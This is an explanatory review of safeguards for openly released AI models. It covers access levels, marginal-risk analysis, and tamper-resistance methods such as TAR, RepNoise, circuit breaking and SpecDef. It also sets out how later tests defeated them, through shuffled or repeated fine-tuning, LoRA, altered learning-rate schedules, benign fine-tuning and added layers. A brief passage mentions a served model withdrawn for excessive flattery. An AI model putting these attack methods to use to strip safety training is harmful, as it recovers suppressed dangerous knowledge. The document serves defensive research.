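# Secure model architectures and robust testing as safeguards against misuse of openly released AI models

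## What do "secure model architecture" and "robust testing" mean for a model anyone can download?

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run on their own machines and change. A hospital or a bank can use such a model without sending confidential records to another firm, and researchers can study its insides, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). But releasing a model ends most of the developer's control over it. A company that serves a model over the internet can filter what users ask, close the accounts of people who abuse it, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. None of that works on a copy running on someone else's computer. Any lasting protection therefore has to be built into the model before release, and the developer has to find out by then how well it holds up. Policy writing calls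 these two tasks "secure model architecture" and "robust testing and validation", but neither term has a settled meaning.

The best open-weight models are now months behind the best proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already set. On December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon Ergo. In the UK AI Security Institute's own tests of hacking ability, an obvious misuse concern, the gap was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, July 2026).

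### What a model consists of, and how much of it developers share

A model's architecture is the design of its network, meaning how many layers of calculation it has and how they connect. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what those calculations do with a given input. Brammer (2023) makes the same distinction in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, between the code that specifies a model's structure and the numeric values that turn an input into an output. Two models with the same architecture can behave very differently because training gave them different weights.

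Developers train a model's weights in stages. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual order. In pretraining, the model learns broad knowledge and basic skills from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers then train it on a much smaller set of high-quality examples, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and finally adjust it to human preferences, which is called alignment. These later stages include refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help with a weapon.

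Pretraining comes before fine-tuning, and that order matters for nearly every design in this field. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that models get most of their core knowledge from pretraining, and that developers struggle to remove it once it is in the weights. Refusal training mostly leaves the knowledge in place and changes how the model responds to requests for it. Anyone who has the weights can then fine-tune the model further on whatever data they like.

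Developers vary widely in how much access to a model they give outsiders. Brammer, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank with roots in Silicon Valley, sorted access into seven levels and rated the risk of malicious use at each. In the table, an API is an interface through which other people's software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers.

| Level | Name | What outsiders get | Risk of malicious use, as Brammer rates it |
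|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully closed | Nothing | Low |
| 1 | Paper publication | A technical description | Low |
| 2 | Query API access | The model's answers | Low to medium |
| 3 | Modular API access | Answers, plus some view of components or training | Medium |
| 4 | Gated download | Files, after registration or approval | Medium to high |
| 5 | Non-gated download | Files, with no tracking, payment or terms of use | Medium to high |
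| 6 | Fully open | Every component | High |

Where there was no published evidence, Brammer relied on a working group's judgment, so the ratings are informed opinion rather than measurement. Gating also gives less protection than its separate row might suggest. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA to researchers case by case, and the weights leaked online one week after it began taking requests.

The scale also fits the subject imperfectly because Brammer's description of downloadable models lets a developer withhold some components, even the weights. A download without weights doesn't give anyone a working model, so access to the weights is what matters for misuse. A "high-openness" model is therefore best understood as one with at least its weights available for download.

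The components that developers withhold can matter too. Eiras and colleagues graded each component of 40 language models from 2019 to 2023 for openness. Weights and the code for running them were split fairly evenly between open and closed, while training data and the code and data for safety evaluations were more often closed. Outsiders could often download a model but could not rerun its developer's safety checks.

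### Where the two measures come from

The pairing of secure architecture with robust testing comes from a second IST study, Kangeter's *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* (June 2024). Kangeter divides the life of an AI system into seven stages, from collecting data to monitoring after launch, and looks for the stage where each safeguard would help most. Restrictions on use become hard to enforce near the open end of IST's scale, so the effort has to move to the stages before release. Kangeter argues that "secure model architectures and robust testing and validation processes" grow in importance at those stages.

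Kangeter never defines "secure model architecture". The architecture stage covers the choice of algorithms and the layout of the network, and Kangeter says that good design at this stage affects a model's resilience to attack. But most of the recommendations for it are policies: roundtables for researchers, security standards for leading labs, grants for joint projects, and protection for whistleblowers. The only technical recommendation is "privacy-preserving AI techniques", and the two examples are federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay with their separate owners, and secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their inputs. Both protect the data that go into a model, but neither hinders someone who has downloaded the finished weights and wants to use them for fraud. The security standards don't help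 here either, because they are meant to prevent the theft of closed models.

The only technical measure at the training and evaluation stage is red teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find weaknesses. For deployment, Kangeter recommends building anomaly detection and continuous monitoring into the architecture, with alerts for possible misuse. This could work on a company's own servers, but with a downloaded copy, the person who can receive the alerts or delete the detector may well be the one misusing the model.

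Building protections into a model before release is still a sensible response to losing control of it afterward. But Kangeter was writing for policymakers, so the engineering details have to come from other sources.

Later policy writing uses "architecture" just as loosely. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for safeguards embedded "directly into model architecture". Its two examples are TAR, a training method meant to make safeguards hard to remove, and machine unlearning, further training meant to erase particular knowledge from a finished model. Both change the weights without changing the network's layout.

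Narrowly, a secure architecture is a choice about the structure of the network. A wider definition, closer to how people use the term, includes any design choice made before release to keep a model hard to misuse even after someone has modified it. The wider definition is more useful here because some of the most promising methods don't change the network's structure.

Robust testing means testing the model in the modified forms that other people could produce, as well as the form the developer ships. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by Tse, Galeev and colleagues for the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, explains why. An ordinary test, which sends prompts to a model and grades the answers, gives only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, since a modified copy may do more. Testers who modify the model themselves can estimate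 the upper limit more closely. Their result still isn't a strict upper bound, because a real attacker may find a better modification. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes this kind of testing on its open-weight model gpt-oss. The company fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the result with other open and closed models.

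### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

External safeguards are the easiest to remove. A filter that screens questions or answers is separate software that runs alongside the model, so anyone running the model can leave it out. Tse and colleagues still think such filters are worth publishing because they help prevent accidental misuse and give honest companies something to build on.

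Anyone who downloads a model can also change its weights, which Casper and colleagues call tampering. Fine-tuning is the best-known kind, but the term also covers pruning (deleting parts of the network), merging one model with another, and steering the activity inside the network while it runs. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that a malicious actor can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

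A developer cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it served from its own machines, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluation found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month when they wrote. It could stop offering the file, but existing copies would still work.

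Developers also lose most of their ability to monitor how an open model is used. Kapoor and colleagues observe that, by default, a developer sees nothing when people run a model on their own computers or on rented cloud machines. A developer could arrange some monitoring with companies that specialise in hosting open models, since these hosts know which models they run, but a careful misuser would presumably avoid them.

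Not everyone who downloads a model is a threat, and downloaders differ in ability. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools and don't modify weights; skilled developers with a single machine; professional teams; and actors with as much money and computing power as the model's developer. Running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes powerful hardware, so fewer people can do it. But these groups can share their work. One capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download as easily as the original. Safeguards therefore have to withstand the most capable group willing to share its work.

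### Four routes to misuse and four families of design

People who want to misuse a downloaded model may have quite different goals, and a safeguard that stops one of them can be useless against another.

Often the knowledge is already in the model and the misuser only wants to remove refusals. If the developer has also applied unlearning, the misuser has to recover the suppressed knowledge. That may be easier than it sounds, because unlearning often hides knowledge without deleting it, as Tse and colleagues report. If the knowledge was never there, the misuser can add it by finding suitable documents and fine-tuning the model on them. The misuser can also leave the weights alone and supply the knowledge in the prompt, by giving the model a textbook chapter or a search tool and asking it to work from that material.

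Designers have answered with four families of method.

*Training that resists fine-tuning* starts with a model that already refuses certain requests or lacks certain knowledge, and aims to keep it that way after others fine-tune it. In one common approach, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights to make the simulated attack less effective. Outside testers have so far undone such defences with far less effort than the designers reported would be needed.

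*Leaving out data* happens earlier, when the developer filters material on a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it.

*Confining knowledge to a removable part* lets the model learn the subject during pretraining, but collects that knowledge in a separate module, which the developer leaves out of the release. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have shown this only at small scale.

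*Locks* make the model depend on something the developer still controls, such as a decryption key, certified hardware, or a few network layers kept on the developer's servers. Strictly speaking, a locked model isn't open-weight, because users can't run all of it independently. Casper and colleagues treat locks as possible steps toward a full release.

Only the removable part, and some of the locks, are architecture in the narrow sense. The families also cover different ground.

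| Family | Remove refusals | Recover suppressed knowledge | Add new knowledge | Supply knowledge in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training that resists fine-tuning | Main aim | Main aim | May slow it | Rarely |
| Leaving out data | No | Yes, as there is nothing to recover | Slows it | No |
| Confining knowledge to a removable part | No | Yes, if the knowledge stayed in that part | Slows it | No |
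| Locks | While the lock holds | While the lock holds | While the lock holds | Only against people without access |

Casper and colleagues read the existing studies as suggesting that filtering training data works durably for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. This makes sense because refusing a request is a behaviour, and no set of documents contains it in the way that a set of papers contains virology.

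The last column is the weakest. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a text containing the answers. Some unlearning methods prevented this in the model as released, but they failed after tampering, and Casper and colleagues know of no defence that survives it. It is less clear how much this gap matters in practice. Human experts search the literature better than novices, and a model ignorant of a field may likewise make poorer use of what it finds. Casper and colleagues think this is plausible but had found no direct test of it in large models.

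No single family of safeguards except a lock is therefore enough for a developer worried about both refusals and knowledge. Tse and colleagues recommend several layers of defence because filtering has limits.

### How to measure resistance

Researchers working on these methods don't expect a built-in safeguard to last forever. Casper and colleagues write that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the realistic goal is to make the work burdensome. Tamper resistance is therefore measured by how much data, computation or money it takes to undo a safeguard by tampering.

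Researchers most often count steps. A step is one update of the weights during fine-tuning, after the model has processed a small batch of examples. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) turns this into an exact definition. Suppose an attacker fine-tunes on *N* examples, each with an input *x* and a wanted output *y*. The model's average error on them, with weights θ, is

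L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f_θ(xᵢ) is what the model produces for the *i*-th input and ℓ measures how far that is from yᵢ. Now fix the attack procedure: which weights it may change, by what rule, in steps of what size. The resistance of the model is the expected number of updates before L falls to a chosen target.

Under this definition, resistance depends on both the model and the attack. A safeguard that holds for thousands of steps under one procedure may fail quickly under another, so a figure means little without the procedure used to measure it. The count also starts only at the first update, and any claim about total computation has to add the computation used in preparation before that.

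A number of training steps can be converted into tokens, computation and cost. Multiplying the steps by the number of examples in each batch and the length of each example in tokens gives the total tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, which gives the computation, and the price of renting processors then gives the cost. For example, 1,000 steps on a model with 7 billion weights, with 16 passages of 2,000 tokens in each batch, use 32 million tokens and about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or some three hours on a single A100 processor. At the rate of $1.80 an hour that Kapoor and colleagues quote for February 2024, this costs between five and six dollars.

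Even a large number of steps can thus cost very little, so Casper and colleagues doubt whether resistance to thousands of steps deters anyone. This cost leaves out things that are hard to price, such as the skill to run the attack, failed attempts, and above all the search for training data. In their view, it is still unknown whether that search is a real obstacle.

### Marginal risk

A measure of resistance describes how hard a model is to misuse, but not how much added harm the misuse would cause. That depends on what the same person could do without the model. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the amount by which an open model raises the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that of closed models or older technology such as web search. If a modified model only provides information already available in an encyclopedia, its marginal risk is small, even if its safeguards were easy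 to remove.

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating how much risk an open model adds. The analyst first identifies a specific threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, and establishes how large that risk already is without open models and what defences already exist. The analyst then examines evidence about the open model itself against this background. The last two steps are to assess how easily society could defend against any new risk and to state the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that this doesn't make the studies wrong, but that the studies alone don't show that open models had made society less safe.

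The paper's two worked cases reached opposite conclusions. It judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low in early 2024, because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence of malicious users succeeding with open ones. It judged the marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent to be considerable. Open image models had made such pictures far easier for non-experts to produce, real victims had suffered, and the software ran on ordinary consumer devices. The judgment about software flaws is now dated, given AISI's more recent measurements of what open models can do. Anyone applying the framework today would have to redo the comparison, which the method allows for because both the model and the baseline change over time.

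People can also misunderstand each other when they use different baselines. A capable open model may add a great deal of risk compared with a world without AI, but much less compared with closed models whose safeguards are unreliable. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe merely because it is closed. They don't offer the framework as a rule for deciding whether to release a model, since it leaves out the benefits of release and any dangers nobody has thought of yet. Tse and colleagues, who also use marginal risk, note that when each release is judged separately, small increases in risk can each look acceptable and still add up to a large one.

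## Can training make a model resist later fine-tuning?

A handful of fine-tuning steps is enough to undo ordinary refusal training. Since 2022, several research groups have tried to train models so that such fine-tuning fails, or at least takes much longer. The developer can choose only the weights it releases, and the attacker then chooses the data, the size of each step and the number of steps. So the developer needs weights that are hard to fine-tune for harmful purposes but can be fine-tuned normally for other purposes.

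### Training against a simulated attacker

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, put this goal in a form that others could measure. Ideally, an attacker should gain nothing by starting from the released model instead of an untrained one. Write θ for the released weights, θ_r for random weights, and D_n for n examples of the harmful task. If M(f(θ, D_n)) is the score that a fine-tuning procedure f reaches, the attacker's advantage is

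E_n(θ) = max_f M(f(θ, D_n)) − max_f M(f(θ_r, D_n))

Each maximum is taken over the procedures the attacker has the resources to try. When the advantage is zero or less, pretraining does not help the attacker with the harmful task.

Henderson and colleagues pursued this with one training loop inside another. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for K steps. In the outer loop, the developer measures the copy's error along the way and adjusts the original weights to make that error larger. Pushing the error up without limit would wreck the model, so the objective also counts errors on a task the developer wants to keep:

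minimise over θ: L_keep(θ) − (1/K) Σ L_harm(θ_k)

Here θ_k denotes the weights after k simulated steps starting from θ. Unlike ordinary safety training, which targets only the released model's behavior, this objective depends on how the model behaves after an attack.

In a very small experiment, Henderson and colleagues tried to stop BERT-tiny, a miniature language model, from learning to infer a person's gender from professional biographies with neutral pronouns, while keeping its ability to infer their profession. Their method simulated fine-tuning attacks during training. Even when the attacker had 50 attempts to find the best fine-tuning settings, the protected model did about as well as a random network at inferring gender, whatever the size of the attacker's dataset. A simpler method with no simulated attack had no visible effect. The most encouraging result was that 16 simulated steps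 were enough to resist real attacks of up to 1,000 steps. But the developer had to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it, and the one task preserved, inferring profession, was part of the training objective.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, brought the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion weights. Their method, TAR, begins with an ordinary unlearning step that scrambles how the model processes text from the target domain. Then come 750 outer steps, in which the developer trains against simulated attacks of 64 steps each:

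minimise over θ: λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

E is an average over a sample of simulated attacks. L_TR is low when the model is still useless in the target domain after an attack. L_retain penalises errors on harmless text and drift in the model's internal activity on that text. The two λ values set the balance between resistance and general ability.

It isn't practical to calculate exactly how a small change in the weights θ would alter the outcome of 64 later steps in a model this large, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It finds the best correction at the shifted position and applies it to the original weights.

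Tamirisa and colleagues also replaced the harm term that Henderson's group had used. When they maximised the attacker's error, it rose sharply for the first few simulated steps, then fell as the attacker recovered. They then switched to maximising entropy, making the attacked model as uncertain as possible about each next word. In their training runs, the effect lasted for the whole simulated attack.

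TAR was tested on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Random guessing scores 25%. The original model scored 70.5% in biology. After TAR it scored 28.1%, and after 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, it averaged 35.2%. The averages for chemistry and cybersecurity stayed below 29%. TAR did less to preserve refusals. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

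SEAM, a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues, takes the name "self-destructing" more literally. Its aim is that harmful fine-tuning should ruin the model for everything else. The reasoning starts from gradients, the lists of numbers that give the direction in which each weight should move. Suppose g_harm is the gradient for the attacker's data and g_benign is the gradient for ordinary text. An attacker who takes a small step of size η changes the error on ordinary text to approximately

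L_benign(θ − η·g_harm) ≈ L_benign(θ) − η·(g_harm · g_benign)

SEAM adds a training term that pushes the cosine similarity between the gradients for harmful data and ordinary text toward −1. When these gradients point in opposite directions, their dot product is negative, so a fine-tuning step that reduces the error on harmful data increases the error on ordinary text. An attacker can then either leave the model safe or break it by fine-tuning it.

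The formula is accurate only for small steps near the released weights, so it can't guarantee what happens later in an attack. The defense also does nothing until someone fine-tunes the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, an evaluation that includes a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, raises this objection to all defenses of this kind. People who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with much less effort, without changing its weights.

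### Scrambling what happens inside the model

A second group of methods changes the model's internal representations. As a model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers and passes it to the next layer. The developer can try to make this list, written h_θ(x) for a text x, useless whenever x is dangerous.

RMU, an unlearning method published along with WMDP, pushes these representations toward noise. It picks a random direction u, which stays the same throughout training, and minimises

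‖h_θ(x_target) − c·u‖² + α·‖h_θ(x_retained) − h_θ₀(x_retained)‖²

The first term pushes the representation of target-domain text toward a meaningless point, at a distance set by c. The second term keeps the representation of other text close to that of the original model, θ₀.

Circuit breaking, also known as representation rerouting, pushes the model's representation of harmful text until it is perpendicular to the original model's representation, rather than towards a fixed target. It does this by penalising max(0, cos(h_θ(x), h_θ₀(x))). Since later layers rely on the original directions, the model tends to produce nonsense instead of a harmful answer.

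Developers can combine this with latent adversarial training, which simulates an attack on the representations. An inner search finds the small disturbance δ to the model's internal activity that makes harmful output most likely, and the outer training teaches the model to behave well in spite of it:

min over θ, max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: L_safe(h_θ(x) + δ)

This resembles TAR's double loop, but the simulated attacker alters the model's activations instead of its weights. Protection against this attacker therefore does not establish protection against fine-tuning. Researchers have also tried the combination on models trained with filtered data.

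Representation noising, or RepNoise, was an attempt to go deeper. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, began from evidence that existing safety training routes around harmful representations and leaves them intact. They set four conditions for a defence: it should resist attack, leave general ability alone, work against harmful examples the developer never used, and still let people fine-tune the model for harmless tasks. Their objective has three parts:

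minimise over θ: L_harmless + α·L_noise − β·L_harmful

The first part preserves ability on harmless text, and the last part makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. L_noise, applied at every layer, measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise. In theory, if those representations were pure noise, they would contain no information about the text for an attacker to use.

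RepNoise resisted harmful fine-tuning well in Rosati and colleagues' own tests. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 harmful questions and answers, with and without the defense, and used a classifier to score the resulting model's harmfulness from 0 to 1. The undefended model scored 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the learning rate (the multiplier that sets the size of each training step), while the defended model scored 0.12 or 0.13. The defense lowered scores on general benchmarks by two points at most, and the model could still be fine-tuned for harmless tasks. The protection disappeared when the researchers left the first ten layers unchanged during the defensive training.

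The RepNoise paper also reports weaknesses in the defence. Higher learning rates and more data could still defeat it. So could fine-tuning on a harmful dataset that differed from the one used in the defence, even when both consisted of harmful questions and answers. This second weakness may be more serious, because a real attacker is unlikely to use the developer's dataset.

### What happened when others repeated the tests

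In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues retested RepNoise and TAR on the protected models that the designers had published. They mostly used the kinds of attack that the designers claimed their methods could resist. Their first change was very small. The original RepNoise code always presented the fine-tuning examples in the same order, so Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times.

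At the two higher learning rates, the most successful attack on RepNoise raised harmfulness almost to the level of the undefended model. For TAR, they reran three attacks from the original study. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third brought biology accuracy back to about 45%. Over five runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning. The original figures fell within the range of the new runs, so Tamirisa and colleagues hadn't misreported anything, but they had seen only part of that range. An attacker can run an attack five times and keep the best result.

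Other small changes had similar effects. Fine-tuning with a widely used training program broke both defences more consistently than fine-tuning with the designers' own code. A different schedule for raising and lowering the learning rate recovered most of TAR's suppressed biology knowledge in every run. Even without fine-tuning, changing only the format of the questions raised an early TAR model's score on the biology questions from near chance to above 45%. The designers' second version fixed that problem but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

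Qi and colleagues also looked at why some attacks on TAR failed. In those runs, enormous gradients in the first few steps distorted the weights and damaged the model. Attacks that avoided this early instability succeeded. The instability looks much like the early spike in error that Tamirisa and colleagues had hoped to remove by switching to entropy. TAR may have protected the model mainly by making the start of fine-tuning unstable, which ordinary engineering practice can correct.

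Averaging results across tests can hide such failures. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined reported an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset. Two others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, and both largely broke the safeguard. Those two results barely affect the average, but someone who wants to recover the knowledge needs only one attack that works. That version claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while a later one claims "hundreds of steps".

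Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They applied each of ten earlier defences to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counted the fine-tuning steps needed to bring WMDP biology accuracy above 60%. Rosati also led the work on RepNoise, so the test isn't fully independent, but he had little reason to make RepNoise look bad. The table gives step counts for the four higher learning rates in the comparison.

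| Method | Result in its designers' tests | Result in later tests by others | Steps to recover biology knowledge, 2026 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 10–30 |
| RMU | – | 65% average biology accuracy after attack (Tamirisa and colleagues) | 23–40 |
| Circuit breaking | – | 85% of harmful requests succeeded after attack (Tamirisa and colleagues) | 23–33 |
| RepNoise | Harmfulness 0.12–0.13 after 10,000 examples | Close to undefended in the worst of five runs (Qi and colleagues) | 30–40 |
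| TAR | 35% average biology accuracy after attack | Above 60% in the best run of each repeated attack (Qi and colleagues) | 66–126 |

TAR outperformed the other methods listed, but only by a few dozen fine-tuning steps. It looked much stronger at the lowest learning rate, where accuracy was still 31% after 510 steps, but this matters little in practice because the attacker sets the learning rate. The comparison also tested RepNoise on suppressing biology knowledge, although it was designed to prevent harmful answers.

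Casper and colleagues surveyed the wider set of second-party tests, including work by Che and colleagues, and estimated that state-of-the-art methods resist around several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Part of that gap comes from counting examples instead of steps, since 300 steps with 64 examples in a batch cover 19,200 examples. But the retests of RepNoise and TAR used the designers' own settings, so the difference in units does not explain the gap in those cases.

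Casper and colleagues find that methods that resist fine-tuning for longer usually take away a good deal of the model's general knowledge and fluency. For example, TAR's designers report that accuracy outside the target domain fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, and that the refusal version's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Qi and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks and also found a notable drop. In addition, they found that the TAR model answered some harmful requests that the original model refused. A developer competing with other open models would find losses of this size hard to accept.

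### Suppressed knowledge and absent knowledge

Qi and colleagues proposed a simple check on whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a model, which is to fine-tune the model on unrelated material. If the knowledge comes back, it must still have been in the weights, because the new material doesn't contain it.

RepNoise and TAR both failed the check. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to restore much of the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. Rosati and colleagues had reported that RepNoise could withstand this kind of fine-tuning, so the two results conflict. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on the same text that TAR had used to preserve harmless knowledge, and the model regained most of its accuracy on dangerous biology.

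The TAR result is perhaps a little less clear-cut because WMDP tests expert knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind, and harmless biology text might teach some of that knowledge directly. But this wouldn't explain why accuracy rose from near chance most of the way back to its old level, or why the early TAR model answered far more questions correctly when the format changed.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, describes research suggesting that current safety training depends on small, localised structures in the model's representations and doesn't reorganise them deeply, so fine-tuning has little to undo. RepNoise was meant to fix this, and its designers had evidence that it did. They trained simple classifiers to detect harmful requests from the model's internal activity, and these became less accurate after RepNoise. However,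 the information could still have been present in a form that these classifiers detect less well, and the recovery after harmless fine-tuning suggests that it was.

Rosati and colleagues also tested a model from *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that had never learned the dangerous biology, because its developers had filtered it out of the pretraining data. At the highest learning rate, this model took 126 steps to pass 60%, no longer than TAR at its best. At the next highest rate, it was still at 48% after 510 steps, while TAR had passed 60% in 66. The filtered model had a different base model and started from a higher score, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of filtering, but they fit the idea that learning a subject takes more training than recovering suppressed knowledge of it.

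Step counts also don't measure how hard it is to find training data, which may matter more than whether an attack takes 60 steps or 600. Finding data is much easier when the knowledge is only suppressed, because almost any fine-tuning data may then work, including harmless data that anyone can download.

### Making all fine-tuning slow

These methods all try to block some kinds of fine-tuning and allow others. A more drastic option is to make the model hard to fine-tune for any purpose. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, 2025) proposed this as a "lock" on training, and the 2026 paper on limits gives the full method, called SpecDef. The lock is contained entirely in the weights and does not depend on a key.

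The method exploits a basic fact about gradient descent, the procedure behind nearly all fine-tuning. Take the simplest possible error curve, a parabola with its lowest point at w = 0:

L(w) = ½λw²

The number λ is the curvature, or how sharply the curve bends. The slope at w is λw, and gradient descent moves against the slope by a distance proportional to the learning rate η:

w_new = w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)·w

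Each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so the distance shrinks only if the learning rate η is between 0 and 2/λ. With a larger learning rate, each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther away than it started, so the error grows without limit, which is called divergence.

A single weight with high curvature can still be trained quickly with a small learning rate. But when several directions share one learning rate, high curvature in one slows progress in the flatter ones. Suppose one direction has curvature 1 and another 0.1. With a learning rate of 1, the error in the first direction vanishes in one step, and the error in the second shrinks by 10% per step, falling below 1% of its starting value after 44 steps. If the first curvature is raised to 1,000, the learning rate has to drop to about 0.001. The second error then shrinks by 0.01% per step and takes about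 46,000 steps to fall below 1%.

In practice, the learning rate also has a lower limit. Computers store weights with limited precision, so updates have no effect if the learning rate is too small. Rosati and colleagues put this limit at around 10⁻⁶ for many language models. If the curvature is so high that training diverges at any learning rate above this limit, the attacker has no usable learning rate.

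The developer therefore wants to raise the curvature without changing what the model does. A toy network with two weights shows that this is possible. It multiplies its input x by b and then by a, so the output is abx. Multiplying b by 10,000 and dividing a by 10,000 leaves every output the same. But if the error is ½(abx − y)², the curvature in the direction of a is b²x², which grows by a factor of 100 million.

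SpecDef does the same with the matrices of a real model. Any weight matrix W can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ contains the singular values, which say how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. These values are the "spectrum" in the method's name. SpecDef multiplies the largest few by a factor α, giving a new matrix W′ = UΣ′Vᵀ, and adds a layer that reverses the stretching:

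(U Σ Σ′⁻¹ Uᵀ) · (U Σ′ Vᵀ) = U Σ Vᵀ = W

Together, the two layers compute exactly the same function as the layer they replace. Rosati and colleagues proved that, under conditions on how the layers line up, the largest singular values of the weight matrices set a lower bound on the model's highest curvature. The method requires no training, and treating ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took under 15 seconds.

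In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the defence modified 25 singular values in each of five layers. With α at 10,000, training diverged in every attempt to recover unlearned biology knowledge, at every learning rate tested. Benchmark scores before fine-tuning changed by about a point at most, even with α at a billion. Three optimisers designed to cope with uneven curvature also failed to overcome the defence, although stopping Muon, the strongest of them, required a larger α.

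Applying SpecDef too weakly can make harmful fine-tuning faster. On gpt-oss-20b with α at 1,000, harmful fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate reached its target in about 16 steps on average, compared with 580 for the unmodified model, though at least one run collapsed. Larger gradients speed up learning as long as they don't cause divergence. Even when SpecDef works as intended, it blocks harmless fine-tuning as well as harmful fine-tuning, so it fails the last of the four conditions that Rosati's group set in 2024. A hospital, for example, could run the model but couldn't adapt it to its own records.

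### Why slowing an attacker has a limit

After building SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues proved that a knowledgeable attacker can undo it with modest effort. Their argument also applies beyond SpecDef. For ordinary gradient descent on a smooth error surface, the standard bound on the number of training steps an attacker needs grows with the curvature and with the distance between the starting weights and the attacker's goal. This leaves a defender three options.

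Trapping the model in a local minimum of the attacker's loss is impractical because such minima are rare in large networks, finding one is computationally intractable, and an attacker can escape it by adding some randomness to the training. Starting the model far from the attacker's goal is also difficult because pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks, and attempts to increase the distance directly have worked poorly. The remaining option is to increase the curvature of the loss. Rosati and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about the network's other components, a defender can raise this curvature without limit only through the weight matrices.

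An attacker who understands this can spread the extreme stretching of one layer over several added layers. If the largest singular value is M, dividing the work among k layers brings it down to the k-th root of M. The model gets larger, but only in proportion to k. Solving M^(1/k) = c for a tolerable level c gives

k = log M / log c

So if the defender squares the stretching, say from 10,000 to 100 million, the attacker needs only twice as many layers. Small-scale experiments followed the predicted pattern: biology accuracy recovered within a few steps, but only once the model had enough extra layers. Because of computing limits, the biology test covered only one defended layer.

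Despite this result, methods like this may still be of some use, because the attacker has to recognise the defence, know how to reverse it and pay to train a larger model. Rosati and colleagues distinguish between safety, which means preventing accidents and casual misuse, and security, which means stopping a skilled attacker. Slower fine-tuning may help with safety, but they don't think it can provide security, and they conclude that researchers need methods that do something other than control the speed of learning. Researchers are still interested in training locks. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, by Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, also aims to let people run a model while restricting unauthorised changes to it.

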